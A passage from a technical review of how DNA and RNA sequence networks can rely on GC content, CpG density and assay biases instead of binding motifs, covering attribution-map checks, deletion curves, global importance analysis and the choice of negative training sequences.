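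MAX deserves more attention than Han and Kim give it. The network often gives a high output without the motif, but its maps can still mark the motif where it occurs, much like the constructed model with GC content and a motif term. Random sequences scored 0.861, almost the same as true positives, even though MAX's core site, CACGTG, would occur by chance in only about 12% of them. Shuffled positives scored at least 0.694. The maps mark the annotated site in roughly a third of sequences, far more often than chance, so anyone looking only at the maps would conclude that the network relies on the motif.

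This doesn't mean that the MAX network gets all its accuracy from composition. Its AUC depends on how it ranks positives against real genomic negatives, and short words were much less useful for MAX than for SP1 and TBP.

### What short words can achieve

Han and Kim measured this with a short-word probe, a simple classifier that receives only the counts of short words in each sequence, not their positions. A full network's AUC exceeded the best probe's by 0.319 for CTCF, 0.240 for GATA1 and 0.202 for MAX, but by only 0.095 for TBP and 0.094 for SP1. Subtracting these gaps from the networks' AUCs gives the probe an AUC of about 0.65 for CTCF and between 0.81 and 0.86 for SP1 and TBP. Short words alone thus provide more than three quarters of the networks' advantage over guessing for SP1 and TBP, and about a third for CTCF.

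A probe shows what the data make possible, but a network could have learned the task differently. The shuffled positives show that the SP1 and TBP networks did respond to something that survives shuffling. The remaining gap of about 0.095 could reflect some use of the motif. A six-base word can hold SP1's entire core, so a probe with words that long would count copies of the motif as well as measure composition.

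In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) found that counts of short words are hard to beat on many other tasks too. They fed the internal representations of five pretrained DNA models, without fine-tuning, to a simple classifier and compared the results with those from counts of six-base words. Across 57 tasks, including promoters, enhancers and transcription factor binding, the word counts did better than DNABERT-2 on 44 and HyenaDNA on 40, but better than NTv3 on only 13.

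Civale and colleagues also shuffled sequences while keeping the exact count of every six-base word. After they retrained the classifier on the shuffled data, its Matthews correlation (an accuracy measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification) fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. So NTv3 seems to use longer patterns more than the two networks that Han and Kim retrained. Han and Kim's explanation may therefore fit the audit's NTv3 results less well, though fine-tuning could change how much all three models use longer patterns.

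Another reason the audit's networks might not have learned the SP1 and TBP motifs is that few of the positive sequences for these factors appear to have an annotated site. *Position* gives the number of sequences per factor and the number with an annotated site. If half of the sequences were positives, about 83% of the CTCF positives had an annotated site, compared with 71% for GATA1, 53% for MAX, 23% for SP1 and 11% for TBP. CTCF, GATA1 and MAX rank in the same order in Han and Kim's corrected scores, with SP1 and TBP again at the bottom. Some of the other positives probably contain weaker sites that UniBind left out, but a network that detected only clear TBP sites would still have missed most of the TBP positives. This may not apply to Han and Kim's networks, because they describe their positive windows as centred on binding sites.

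### Equal GC content with different numbers of CpGs

Han and Kim say that composition alone comes close to solving the task for SP1 and TBP, but also that background composition doesn't separate the positives from the negatives. These statements seem to conflict, but the second is based on GC content, which reaches an AUC of only 0.569 at best. Composition includes more than GC content, and two sequences with the same number of Gs and Cs can have very different numbers of CpGs.

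A window of $N$ bases has $N-1$ pairs of adjacent bases. If a fraction $g$ of its bases is G or C, split evenly, the expected number of CpGs is

$$(N-1)\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)^2 r$$

where $r$ is 1 for random DNA and about 0.21 for the human genome on average, according to *Orphan CpG Islands Identify Numerous Conserved Promoters in the Mammalian Genome*. The positive windows for SP1 and TBP have an average GC content of 58%. In random DNA with that GC content, 512 bases would contain 511 × 0.29², or about 43 CpGs. Genomic DNA with the same GC content and the average depletion would contain about 9.

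| 512 bases of | GC content | Expected CpGs |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic DNA with average depletion | 40% | 4 |
| Genomic DNA with average depletion | 58% | 9 |
| Random DNA with equal base frequencies | 50% | 32 |
| Random DNA | 58% | 43 |
| CpG island with one CpG per ten bases | about 65% | 51 |

The 65% is the typical GC content of CpG islands reported in *Pervasive and CpG-dependent promoter-like characteristics of transcribed enhancers*. The figure of 9 is probably too low for actual GC-matched negatives, because GC-rich parts of the genome include some islands. Even so, a negative can match a promoter in GC content and have far fewer CpGs.

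CpG density is a likely explanation for the results on SP1 and TBP, but Han and Kim did not test it. They call the windows around TBP sites CpG islands without reporting any CpG counts, and the average GC content of 58% suggests that many may not qualify. CpG density does fit several of their results. Dinucleotide shuffling preserves the number of CpGs, which would explain why the shuffled positives still scored highly. A random sequence has about 32 CpGs, more than three times as many as the average genomic window at 58% GC, which would explain why a network that responds to CpGs classifies it as bound.

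The biology of SP1 and TBP is also consistent with this result. *CG dinucleotides enhance promoter activity independent of DNA methylation* mapped SP1 in mouse embryonic stem cells and found its bound motifs enriched in CpG islands. *Intergenic, gene terminal, and intragenic CpG islands in the human genome* lists SP1 among the proteins thought to protect islands from methylation, which would help preserve their CpGs. Zhou, Huang and Li chose TBP as the AT-rich counterpart to SP1, but a 15-base site has little effect on the composition of a 512-base window, and the average GC contents for the two factors are 0.582 and 0.580. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* also reports that fewer than 15% of promoters have a TATA box. The audit's intended contrast between a GC-rich and an AT-rich factor is therefore absent from the 512-base windows given to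 the networks.

A probe whose only input is the number of CpGs would be a quick test. If it reached an AUC close to 0.8 for SP1 and TBP, CpG density would explain most of what the short-word probe achieved. Researchers could also match the negatives in both GC and CpG content. The documentation quoted in *HOMER Results* treats the two as separate options, so if a paper reports only "matched composition", readers can't tell which one its negatives match.

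### Deletion curves that don't start or end where they should

A deletion curve is informative only if the network gives a low score to a sequence with no information left. Han and Kim checked this by replacing every base with N, the letter for an unknown base. The output was between 0.032 and 0.200 for four of the factors but 0.596 for CTCF, so the CTCF network classified the all-N sequence as bound.

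The rest of the CTCF curve is just as strange. On a sample of 200 sequences, masking the 32 highest-scoring bases lowered the average output from 0.676 to 0.555. The output then rose to 0.767 after 128 bases, a quarter of the sequence, and dropped to 0.596 at the end. The Ns apparently acted as evidence for binding. Masking 32 random bases instead of the highest-scoring ones lowered the output further, to 0.401. Judged by this curve alone, the CTCF map would look unfaithful, but it was the best of the five at finding the annotated site.

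The deletion curves for the other factors are easier to interpret, and they provide some evidence that the SP1 and TBP maps were meaningful. Han and Kim compared deleting bases in the order the map ranked them with deleting them in random order, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). A positive value means that the bases ranked highest in the map mattered more than random ones.

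| Factor | Output for an all-N input | Advantage over random deletion ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.596 | −0.13 |
| SP1 | 0.200 | 1.02 |
| TBP | 0.187 | 1.19 |
| GATA1 | 0.060 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.032 | 2.32 |

An advantage of about one standard deviation is large for maps that almost never highlight the annotated site. It suggests that the maps highlighted bases the networks were using, but not the motif. This is probably the best support for the claim that the maps did not fail.

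The position of the highest SP1 score raises doubts about whether the SP1 maps reflect a reliance on composition. Han and Kim report that this score falls at position 5 of the window, while the site is at position 244. For CTCF, the highest score is at position 230 and the site is at 236. If the SP1 network responded to CpGs or other short words anywhere in the window, the peaks should be scattered, with a typical position near the middle. A peak at the edge looks more like an artefact of how the network or integrated gradients handles the start of a sequence. They treat the position only as further evidence that the motif wasn't used, and they didn't test whether the maps accurately show a reliance on composition.

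### Masking and tokens

In DNABERT-2, masking a base also changes how its neighbours are grouped into tokens. The model uses byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent combinations of letters into longer tokens. *DNA Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces the number of tokens about fivefold compared with overlapping words. An N in the middle of a token breaks it up. For example, TATAAAA is a single token, but masking its fourth base could split it into TAT, N and AAA.

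Han and Kim counted the tokens in 20 random sequences of 512 bases:

| Bases masked | Tokens in DNABERT-2 | Relative to the unmasked sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 142.3 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 186.2 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 253.1 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 445.9 | 4.00 |

HyenaDNA reads one base at a time, so its token count stays at 513. Its deletion curve therefore measures the effect of removing bases, while DNABERT-2's also measures the effect of splitting the rest of the sequence differently. This problem is worst within the first 20 to 50 positions, where the curves are most informative because Zhou, Huang and Li saw the methods separate there.

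Han and Kim suggest that this splitting could also explain why the audit's deletion areas for SP1 and TBP were all close to the maximum. That seems unlikely for the values Zhou, Huang and Li discuss in their main text, because those came from NTv3, not DNABERT-2.

Kurth and colleagues had already used a remedy in April 2026, when they compared DNABERT-2 with a convolutional network. They replaced whole tokens for DNABERT-2 and single bases for the convolutional network, but altered the same number of bases for both models in each round. They altered 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the sequence, using an unknown symbol, random bases or complementary bases as replacements. As a control, they also altered the lowest-scoring positions first. Altering up to 20% of the sequence this way changed the predictions only slightly, as it should if the maps are faithful.

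Replacing whole tokens makes the comparison between networks fairer, but an unknown symbol could still count as evidence for one class, as N did for CTCF. Random bases avoid the unknown symbol but can create new patterns, as Kurth and colleagues warn. In a network that responds to CpGs, they could also raise the prediction by adding CpGs to a sequence that had few. Using several replacements at least shows whether a result depends on the choice.

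### Motif ablation and repeated training

The most direct test of whether a network needs the motif is to remove it and leave the composition unchanged. Han and Kim replaced the annotated site with other bases of the same composition and, as a control, replaced an unrelated stretch of equal length elsewhere in the sequence. The difference between the two outputs measures how much the prediction depended on the site. Piroozeh and colleagues lacked this control when they removed the ACS from yeast origins. Han and Kim show the results only as box plots, and they neither give the size of the drop for any factor nor discuss it in the text. The case for SP1 and TBP therefore rests on the shuffles and the short-word probe. The size of the drop would have been especially useful for MAX, where the map and the shuffled sequences give conflicting evidence.

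Han and Kim also trained each network several times, starting from different random seeds, and calculated the corrected score for each run:

| Factor | Runs | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 5 | 0.503 | 0.678 | 0.568 |
| GATA1 | 5 | 0.271 | 0.491 | 0.409 |
| MAX | 3 | 0.276 | 0.326 | 0.293 |
| SP1 | 3 | −0.022 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| TBP | 3 | −0.022 | 0.006 | −0.011 |

The scores for SP1 and TBP stayed close to zero in every run, so the finding that their maps are uninformative is stable. The ranking of GATA1 above MAX is less certain. GATA1 looked like the most stable factor after three runs, with scores within 0.009 of each other, but the next two runs scored 0.316 and 0.271, about the same as MAX. Those two scores were about 0.17 lower than the first three, although the AUC had changed by no more than 0.004.

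Networks that predict equally well can therefore produce maps that agree with the known sites to very different degrees. The networks may differ in how much they rely on the motif, or the maps may differ in how well they show it. Repeating the motif ablation on each run would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the maps from a single trained network are weak evidence about what the architecture usually learns. The usual error bars come from resampling sequences within one run, so they don't include the variation between runs. For CTCF, they extend 0.019 to each side, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.066.

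### The reporting checklist

Han and Kim ask researchers who publish overlap scores or deletion curves to report four things:

1. the prediction for a fully masked input, before showing any deletion curve;
2. the chance level and the corrected value for every overlap score;
3. the result of a composition screen;
4. whether they altered bases or tokens, if they compare networks that split DNA differently.

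All four checks need few resources, and none needs a laboratory. Only the composition screen tests composition directly, but its result shouldn't be treated as a simple pass or fail. MAX scored higher than SP1 on shuffled positives, yet its maps located the site far above chance and SP1's did not. Reporting the short-word probe and a motif ablation alongside the screen would make such cases easier to interpret. The checklist also leaves out repeated training runs, even though Han and Kim conclude that three runs are too few to measure the variation.

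## RNA-binding proteins: measuring a GC bias by inserting sequences

Researchers can measure a motif's effect by inserting it into sequences that lack it, the reverse of motif ablation, which removes a motif from a real sequence. They can insert a run of Gs and Cs in the same way and compare the two effects on one scale. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Global importance analysis* (2021), using networks that predict how strongly proteins bind RNA. The networks used the known motifs, but nearly all the networks also gave higher scores to RNAs with extra Gs and Cs at one end.

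The idea slightly predates the paper usually cited for it. Koo and Ploenzke (2019) had already given the formula in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*. They trace its first use in genomics to Koo, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Sequence-Structure Preferences of RNA-Binding Proteins with Convolutional Residual Networks*.

### The RNAcompete data and the ResidualBind network

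RNA uses the same bases as DNA, except that U replaces T. Its strands are written with the 5′ end on the left and the 3′ end on the right. RNAcompete is an assay that measures which short RNAs a protein prefers to bind. According to the review *Decoding RNA–protein interactions using high-throughput methods*, researchers mix the protein with about 75 times as many RNA molecules, so that the RNAs compete for it, and then pull the protein out with the RNA attached. They label this RNA with one dye and the starting mixture with another, and let both stick to a microarray, a slide with a matching DNA spot for each RNA. The binding score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two signals.

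The 2013 dataset contains 244 experiments on 207 proteins, all using the same pool of about 241,000 RNAs, each 38 to 41 bases long. The pool includes every possible nine-base word at least 16 times. It has no promoters or CpG islands, and each motif occurs next to many different bases. If GC-rich RNAs still score higher, the cause must be the proteins or the assay rather than genome layout.

ResidualBind is a convolutional network that predicts an RNA's binding score from its sequence. The researchers trained a separate copy for each experiment on half of the RNA pool and tested it on the other half. The average correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.69, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for two methods based on weight matrices and 0.46 for one based on short subsequences. But attribution maps of networks like this mostly show motifs that the older methods had already found, so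 they did not reveal what else the networks had learned.

### Inserting a pattern and averaging the change

Global importance analysis takes $N$ background sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and runs the network on each of them. It then overwrites the bases from position $i$ onwards with a chosen pattern $\phi$, runs the network again, and averages the change:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(f\bigl(x_n^{\phi,i}\bigr) - f(x_n)\Bigr)$$

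Here $x_n^{\phi,i}$ is the $n$th background with the pattern inserted. The difference for one background is the pattern's local importance, and the average of these differences is its global importance. ResidualBind's outputs are standardised binding scores, so an importance of 2 means the pattern raises the predicted score by two standard deviations.

A motif's effect in a single sequence depends on the rest of that sequence. A second copy may make the first redundant, or the neighbouring bases may strengthen its effect. Averaging over many random surrounding sequences evens out these differences. Inserting the motif also removes the correlation between it and its usual surroundings, because the researcher decides which sequences receive it, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to a treatment.

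Suppose we apply the constructed model with GC content and a motif term to real sequences, and those with the motif have a GC content of 0.60 while those without it have 0.50. Their average logits are 3 and −3, so a simple comparison would attribute a difference of 6 to the motif. Inserting the motif into the sequences without it raises the logit by only about 2, which is correct. Insertion also avoids the overcounting in the mutagenesis map, because it adds the whole motif at once.

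For the protein RBFOX1, the researchers inserted every possible six-base word at the centre of the backgrounds. UGCAUG, the motif known from laboratory work, had the largest effect. A second and a third copy each added about as much as the first, unless the copies were too close together. The effects of seven versions of the site also closely followed their measured binding strengths ($R^2$ = 0.89 in the plot in *Global importance analysis*). These results are much better evidence that the network uses the motif than a match between an attribution map and a motif database.

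The background sequences can also be designed to fold into a structure that tests the hypothesis. The yeast protein VTS1 prefers its motif in the loop of a hairpin, which forms when an RNA folds back and pairs with itself. The mutagenesis maps showed the motif, with apparent noise on either side, in both high-scoring and low-scoring RNAs. The researchers therefore designed RNAs that fold into hairpins and inserted the motif in either the loop or the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding with the motif in the loop, so the apparent noise around it probably reflected the pairing of the stem.

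### Choosing the backgrounds

If the backgrounds are unlike the data the network learned from, its outputs may mean little. If they are real sequences, they may contain other patterns that distort the average. The team tried seven kinds of background, with 1,000 sequences of each:

- sequences drawn from the average base frequencies at each position
- random shuffles of real RNAs
- dinucleotide shuffles of real RNAs
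- real RNAs from each of the four quartiles of measured binding, which makes four sets

All seven gave consistent results. *Global importance analysis* attributes this to the diversity of the RNAcompete pool and warns that results may be less consistent on other datasets. For ChIP-seq, it suggests using the negative sequences as backgrounds.

The choice matters more for a network that outputs a probability. The constructed model shows why, if we ignore the slight change in GC content caused by the insertion itself:

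| GC content of the background | Probability without the motif | Probability with the motif | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.55 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 0.60 | 73% | 95% | 22 |

The motif adds 2 to the logit in every row, but its global importance on the probability scale ranges from almost nothing to 46 percentage points. A researcher who used only AT-rich backgrounds would conclude that the network ignores the motif. Reporting the change in the logit would solve the problem here, but not in a network where the motif and GC content interact.

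Researchers still use the method, with different backgrounds. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* applied it to a network that predicts whether short proteins clump together. The backgrounds were 25,000 of the network's own training sequences, a sensible choice because those sequences were random and so cover a very wide range of contexts. *inMOTIFin* (2025) presents software that automates the insertions. In its demonstration, the software inserted motifs for GATA factors, TAL factors, or both into 1,000 shuffled genomic sequences of 200 bases. The journal version, from January 2026, adds that users can set the GC content of the backgrounds, which makes it easy to repeat an insertion at several GC levels.

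### The GC experiment

The GC bias first appeared in the mutagenesis maps of the highest-scoring RNAs, which in many experiments showed high scores for Gs and Cs near the 3′ end as well as the known motif. To measure it, the researchers inserted the best six-base word for each experiment at the centre of 41-base backgrounds, then added GCGCGC at the 5′ or 3′ end. As a control, they inserted GCGCGC at the 3′ end without the motif.

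They summarised each experiment as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\hat{I}(\text{motif and GCGCGC})}{\hat{I}(\text{motif alone})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the extra Gs and Cs add nothing, and below 1 they lower the prediction. At 1.5, a third of the combined effect comes from GCGCGC, and at 2, half of it does. The 3′ effect was present in nearly all the experiments, and its size varied from protein to protein. (Koo and Ploenzke had reported it for only a subset of the proteins two years earlier.)

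*Global importance analysis* plots the ratios in a histogram with an axis from 0 to 5 and gives no average in the text. A second histogram, of the 5′ ratio minus the 3′ ratio, has an axis from about −4 to 1. If the axes fit the data, GCGCGC at the 3′ end must have added more than the motif itself in at least a few experiments. It is unclear how many, but the notebook that draws the histograms is public in Koo's *ResidualBind*, the code that accompanies the paper, so anyone could calculate the median.

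This case differs from the constructed model and from SP1 and TBP because the maps showed the bias and the model did use the motif. The remaining question was how much each contributed. The bias was probably visible because it was concentrated at one end of a 41-base RNA, where a few bases shared the whole effect, rather than hundreds as in the constructed model.

Even a precise ratio would not give the share of the network's accuracy that comes from GC content, because that also depends on how often each feature varies. A specific six-base motif appears in only about 0.9% of random 41-base RNAs, whereas the number of Gs and Cs at the 3′ end varies across the whole pool. Suppose that the motif adds 4 to the predicted score, that GCGCGC at the 3′ end adds 1 compared with six random bases, and that every G or C there counts equally. The ratio is then only 1.25, but across the pool the 3′ end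 contributes about 0.17 to the variance of the predictions, compared with about 0.14 from the motif. Real networks also respond to imperfect copies of the motif, which would raise the motif's share.

### Where the bias may come from

The researchers don't know what causes the effect, but say that many steps of the RNAcompete protocol could have produced it. The best argument that the assay is responsible is how widespread the effect is. The 207 proteins have many different motifs, and it would be odd if nearly all of them also preferred Gs and Cs at the same end of an RNA. A fault in the procedure shared by all the experiments would easily explain this. Computer predictions of RNA folding showed no consistent structure that could account for the effect.

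This explanation is compatible with the variation between proteins. If the assay added the same amount to the score of every RNA with a GC-rich 3′ end, $R$ would still vary, because its denominator is the strength of the motif. A constant bias of 1 gives an $R$ of 1.25 for a motif worth 4 and 1.5 for a motif worth 2. The control without the motif is more useful, because a constant assay bias should raise the prediction by the same amount whether or not the motif is present. But the paper shows this control only as box plots for three of the proteins, and doesn't discuss whether the effects of the motif and the GC-rich end are additive.

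Another team had already found an unexplained bias in RNAcompete data while modelling how LIN41, a protein that recognises small hairpins, binds RNA (*Evolutionary plasticity of the NHL domain underlies distinct solutions to RNA recognition*). RNAs containing AAA generally scored slightly higher, and those containing CCC slightly lower. The team suspected that the pulldown step favours some sequences and that comparing the results with the starting mixture doesn't fully correct for this. They reduced the problem by setting all enrichment values between −2 and 2 to zero. Their finding supports the idea that the assay has sequence biases, but not that it causes the 3′ effect, because C-rich RNAs scored lower here.

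The microarray is another possible source of the bias. G pairs with C more tightly than A pairs with T, so GC-rich sequences stick better to their spots on the array. *Comparison and calibration of transcriptome data from RNA-Seq and tiling arrays* found a correlation of 0.30 between a gene's GC content and its microarray signal, compared with 0.16 for sequencing. However, RNAcompete divides the signal of the bound RNA by that of the starting mixture, which should cancel much of this bias. Tighter pairing alone also doesn't explain why the 3′ end matters more than the 5′ end.

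Newer data may help settle the matter. *A resource of RNA-binding protein motifs across eukaryotes reveals evolutionary dynamics* extends RNAcompete to 277 more proteins. According to its earlier version, *Reconstructing the sequence specificities of RNA-binding proteins across eukaryotes*, the researchers centre and scale each RNA's signal across all the proteins, which should remove most of any bias that raises the same RNAs in every experiment. If networks trained on the adjusted signals no longer responded to the 3′ end, the cause would have to be something the experiments share.

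Like held-out chromosomes, the held-out half of the pool could not have exposed the bias, because it went through the same assay. *Global importance analysis* suggests that learning such biases may be why neural networks far outperform methods based on short subsequences on held-out RNAcompete data but have a much smaller advantage on data from living cells.

### What an insertion can miss

Koo and Ploenzke acknowledge that inserting sequences can miss important features that nobody thought to test, and they recommend using attribution maps to generate hypotheses first. This worked for the 3′ bias but would work less well for a diffuse signal, which attribution maps tend to hide.

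In *TSPTFBS 2.0*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 389 plant transcription factors and reached a median AUC of 0.9997, compared with 0.739 from scanning for the best motif. The negatives were random stretches of DNA between genes, with no reported matching for GC content. To measure what each motif adds to the prediction, the team inserted the motifs found by TF-MoDISco at five positions in 1,000 negatives and averaged the change. Because this procedure tested only motifs, with no GC-rich or AT-rich insertions for comparison, it can't show whether the gap in AUC comes from weaker binding sites, combinations of motifs or composition.

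Inserted sequences can also be unlike anything in the training data, even if the backgrounds are realistic. If six-base words were evenly spread, about 26 of the roughly 108,000 RNAs used to train each network would have GCGCGC at a given position. The expected number that also have a particular six-base word at the centre is below 0.01. The network's response to both words together is therefore an extrapolation from RNAs that contain only one of them.

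Some of the difference between the two ends could also come from the design of the RNA pool. *The RNA-binding protein SERBP1 functions as a novel oncogenic factor in glioblastoma* reports that every RNA in the pool starts with AGA or AGG, because the enzyme that makes the RNA needs a suitable start. Inserting GCGCGC at the 5′ end overwrites part of this start and creates an RNA that doesn't exist in the pool, while inserting it at the 3′ end leaves the start intact. Moving the 5′ insertion a few bases inwards would be an easy check. Trying other GC-rich words would also help, since GCGCGC is only one of 64 six-base words made entirely of G and C, and the networks may respond to it in particular.

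A short insertion is also a poor measure of how composition affects the output over a long sequence. In the constructed model, inserting GCGCGC into a 500-base background with a GC content of 0.50 adds three Gs or Cs on average and raises the logit by 0.24. The motif raises it by 2, so it would seem about eight times as important as GC content, although the difference in GC content between the two kinds of sequence contributes 4 to the logit. Measuring that contribution requires changing the GC content of the whole background, ideally with and without the motif.

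## Bound and unbound copies of the same motif, and the choice of negatives

In genomic datasets, researchers' choice of negatives partly determines how the two classes differ. If the negatives contain less G and C than the positives, counting Gs and Cs helps a network tell the classes apart. Finding the motif doesn't help if every negative contains it too. Two models trained on the same positives but different negatives can therefore rely on different features.

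### Ten sets of negatives for open chromatin

In *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020) compared different negatives for the same positives. The positives were 300-base regions of accessible DNA (open chromatin) from seven experiments on five human cell lines. For each experiment, they built ten sets of negatives. Three were genomic sequences matched to the positives' GC content within 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. The other seven were shuffled positives that kept the count of every word of a given length, from one base to seven. The one-base shuffle preserves only base composition, while the seven-base shuffle preserves nearly everything, including most motif matches (about 46, compared with 47 in the positives).

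The researchers trained two convolutional networks and a gkm-SVM, a simpler classifier that compares sequences by the short words they share and allows gaps in those words. The choice of model made little difference to how well they recognised open chromatin, but the choice of negatives made a large one. For the gkm-SVM, the average AUCs on a held-out chromosome were:

| Negatives in training | Tested on genomic negatives | Tested on shuffled negatives |
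|---|---|---|
| Genomic, GC tolerance 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Dinucleotide shuffles | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The model trained on shuffled negatives lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing when tested on genomic negatives, while the model trained on genomic negatives lost less than a fifth of its advantage when tested on shuffled ones. Testing the first model only on shuffled negatives makes it look like the better of the two.

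Krützfeldt and colleagues attribute the drop to rare words. They looked up how often each of the 65,536 possible eight-base words occurs in the human genome. On average, the words in the genomic negatives were the most common, those in open chromatin were less common, and those in the shuffled sequences were the rarest. A model can therefore learn to recognise artificial DNA by its unusual words. The researchers may have exaggerated this effect by generating 200 shuffles of each positive and keeping the one that shared the fewest eight-base words with the original.

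The 0.83 in the table is also evidence about composition, because dinucleotide shuffles have the same GC content and number of CpGs as the positives. DNABERT, trained on random negatives without GC matching, also started from an AUC of 0.90 on yeast origins, but it fell to 0.69 on shuffled ones. Matching the negatives may have forced the gkm-SVM to learn more from the order of the bases. The comparison is only suggestive, since the organism, the model, the type of shuffle and the amount of data all differed.

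The GC tolerance made almost no difference to these AUCs, but it did matter when Krützfeldt and colleagues used the models to predict how strongly about 2,200 candidate liver enhancers switch on a reporter gene. The models trained with the loosest GC matching did best. The researchers found that even the strictest setting had failed to match the most GC-rich regions properly, and they conclude that this led the models to learn GC content instead of specific patterns. They did not test this by changing the GC content of the inputs. But in earlier work a measure of GC content alone correlated with enhancer activity at 0.24, and their best model reached only 0.30, so GC content could account for much of what the models predicted.

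This result suggests that GC content is more than an artefact, because the models that could use it more did better on an independent experiment. Krützfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that GC-rich open chromatin, such as promoters in CpG islands, may carry a real signal that strict matching would remove.

### Why shuffled negatives are easy

Five years earlier, Setty and Leslie (2015), in *SeqGL Identifies Context-Dependent Binding Signals in Genome-Wide Regulatory Element Maps*, found that shuffled negatives make the task easier. They trained a classifier on 105 ChIP-seq experiments, using short DNA words as features. Each positive was 150 bases around a peak summit, and each negative was a 150-base stretch 300 bases upstream. The AUCs rose significantly when they used dinucleotide shuffles as negatives instead.

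Nearby DNA is a harder negative partly because its base composition is similar to the positive's. The GC-rich stretches that Faltejsková and colleagues found around binding sites typically span 1,000 bases or more, so a negative 300 bases away usually comes from the same stretch. The negative may also contain binding sites for the same factor or its partners, which would make it harder to tell from the positive.

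Dinucleotide shuffles can still be a good background for motif enrichment, as Worsley Hunt and colleagues found. An enrichment program counts matches to a fixed list of motifs, so it ignores most of the unusual words that shuffling creates, whereas a network trained on shuffles can use any of them. Shuffles are also more useful for testing a network than for training it, because a network that has seen only natural DNA cannot have learned the signs of shuffling.

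### Thirty-eight factors and the surroundings of their motifs

When the negatives also contain the motif, a network has to use other sequence features to tell them from the positives. Zheng, Lamkin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks identify sequence context features predictive of transcription factor binding*, used such negatives for 38 factors in GM12878, a line of human white blood cells. The motif alone doesn't explain where the factor SP1 binds, since it has about 3.6 million matches in the human genome and SP1 binds fewer than 1% of them in these cells. Piroozeh and colleagues later did the same for yeast, using negatives that contain the ACS.

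For each factor, the researchers found all matches to the motif and took the 1,000 bases centred on each. A match inside a ChIP-seq peak counted as bound. Unbound matches outnumbered bound ones by an average of 433 to 1, so the researchers drew equal numbers of each, matched by how well the site fits the weight matrix. They started from a network trained on 919 experimental profiles and fine-tuned a copy for each factor.

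The networks reached an average AUC of 0.941. Blanking out the central motif lowered it by only 0.015, so nearly all the information came from the surrounding sequence, as intended. The exception was CTCF, whose AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.798. Its bound and unbound sites apparently differ within the motif in ways that a weight matrix doesn't capture.

Composition was one possible source of the remaining accuracy. The AUC was higher for factors with a larger difference in GC content between bound and unbound sequences (r = 0.58), a relationship that accounts for about a third of the variation between factors. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained new networks on sequences matched in GC content as well as motif strength. In a third version, they also required every motif to lie in open chromatin. For comparison, they checked how well the accessibility predicted by the original pretrained network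 could separate the same sequences:

| How bound and unbound sequences were matched | AUC of the fine-tuned networks | AUC of predicted accessibility alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motif strength | 0.941 | 0.882 |
| Motif strength and GC content | 0.928 | 0.841 |
| Motif strength, GC content and open chromatin | 0.795 | 0.634 |

Matching GC content lowered performance by only 0.013, so GC content was dispensable, but the first networks may still have relied on it. A network trained without one clue can learn to use others correlated with it, which here include the motifs of other promoter-binding factors and the number of CpGs. These can still differ after GC matching. Testing the first networks on the GC-matched sequences without retraining would show whether they relied on GC content.

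Restricting the data to open chromatin had a ten times larger effect, so most networks had largely learned to recognise accessible DNA. The sample sizes also fell by half on average, which may explain some of the drop in AUC. Still, 32 of the 38 networks kept an AUC above 0.7, and something other than average GC content or openness must account for that.

The networks trained on GC-matched data were also not very specific, since most could predict the binding of most other factors well. For 33 factors, the factor's own network performed best, but the median margin over the next-best network was only 0.017. A model can therefore be highly accurate for a factor while using mostly features that many factors share.

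### Which context features scored highly

To find those features, Zheng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that combines gradients with the activity of a network's filters. For each factor, they averaged the scores within each five-base word outside the central motif and tested which words were enriched in the top-scoring 1%.

Additional copies of the factor's own motif often scored highly, as did the motifs of known partners, such as NFY for SP1. In the networks without GC matching, the NFY and ETS motifs stood out. Both are typical of promoters, which made up about 56% of the peaks. Motifs for AP-1, RUNX and IRF, which are pioneer factors that can open closed chromatin and so allow others to bind, were also prominent. These motifs became less prominent when all sequences came from open chromatin, as one would expect if the networks had used them mainly to predict openness.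 Other features became clearer. For NRSF, the odds ratio for a GATA-like word rose from 1.7 to 11.5.

These results make biological sense, but the method could hardly have revealed a reliance on overall composition. It keeps only the highest-scoring 1% of words, which removes most of a diffuse signal, as TF-MoDISco's threshold does. The researchers then matched these words to published motifs by eye. The YY1 profile may reflect a diffuse preference, since the important bases were spread across the full 1,000 bases, but scattered motifs could produce the same profile.

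### Composition in the model, in the cell and in the dataset

Discussions of GC bias often mix up three questions that need different experiments:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model use composition? | Change the composition of its inputs and rerun it. |
| Does composition affect binding in the cell? | Change the DNA around a motif and measure binding. |
| Did the dataset create the link between composition and the label? | Change the negatives or the assay and see whether the link persists. |

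A factor may prefer GC-rich surroundings, poorly matched negatives may make that preference look larger than it is, and a network may rely on the exaggerated difference, all at the same time. Evidence that composition matters in the cell therefore doesn't show that a given model weights it correctly, and a model's reliance on GC content doesn't show that the data are at fault.

### Does composition affect binding?

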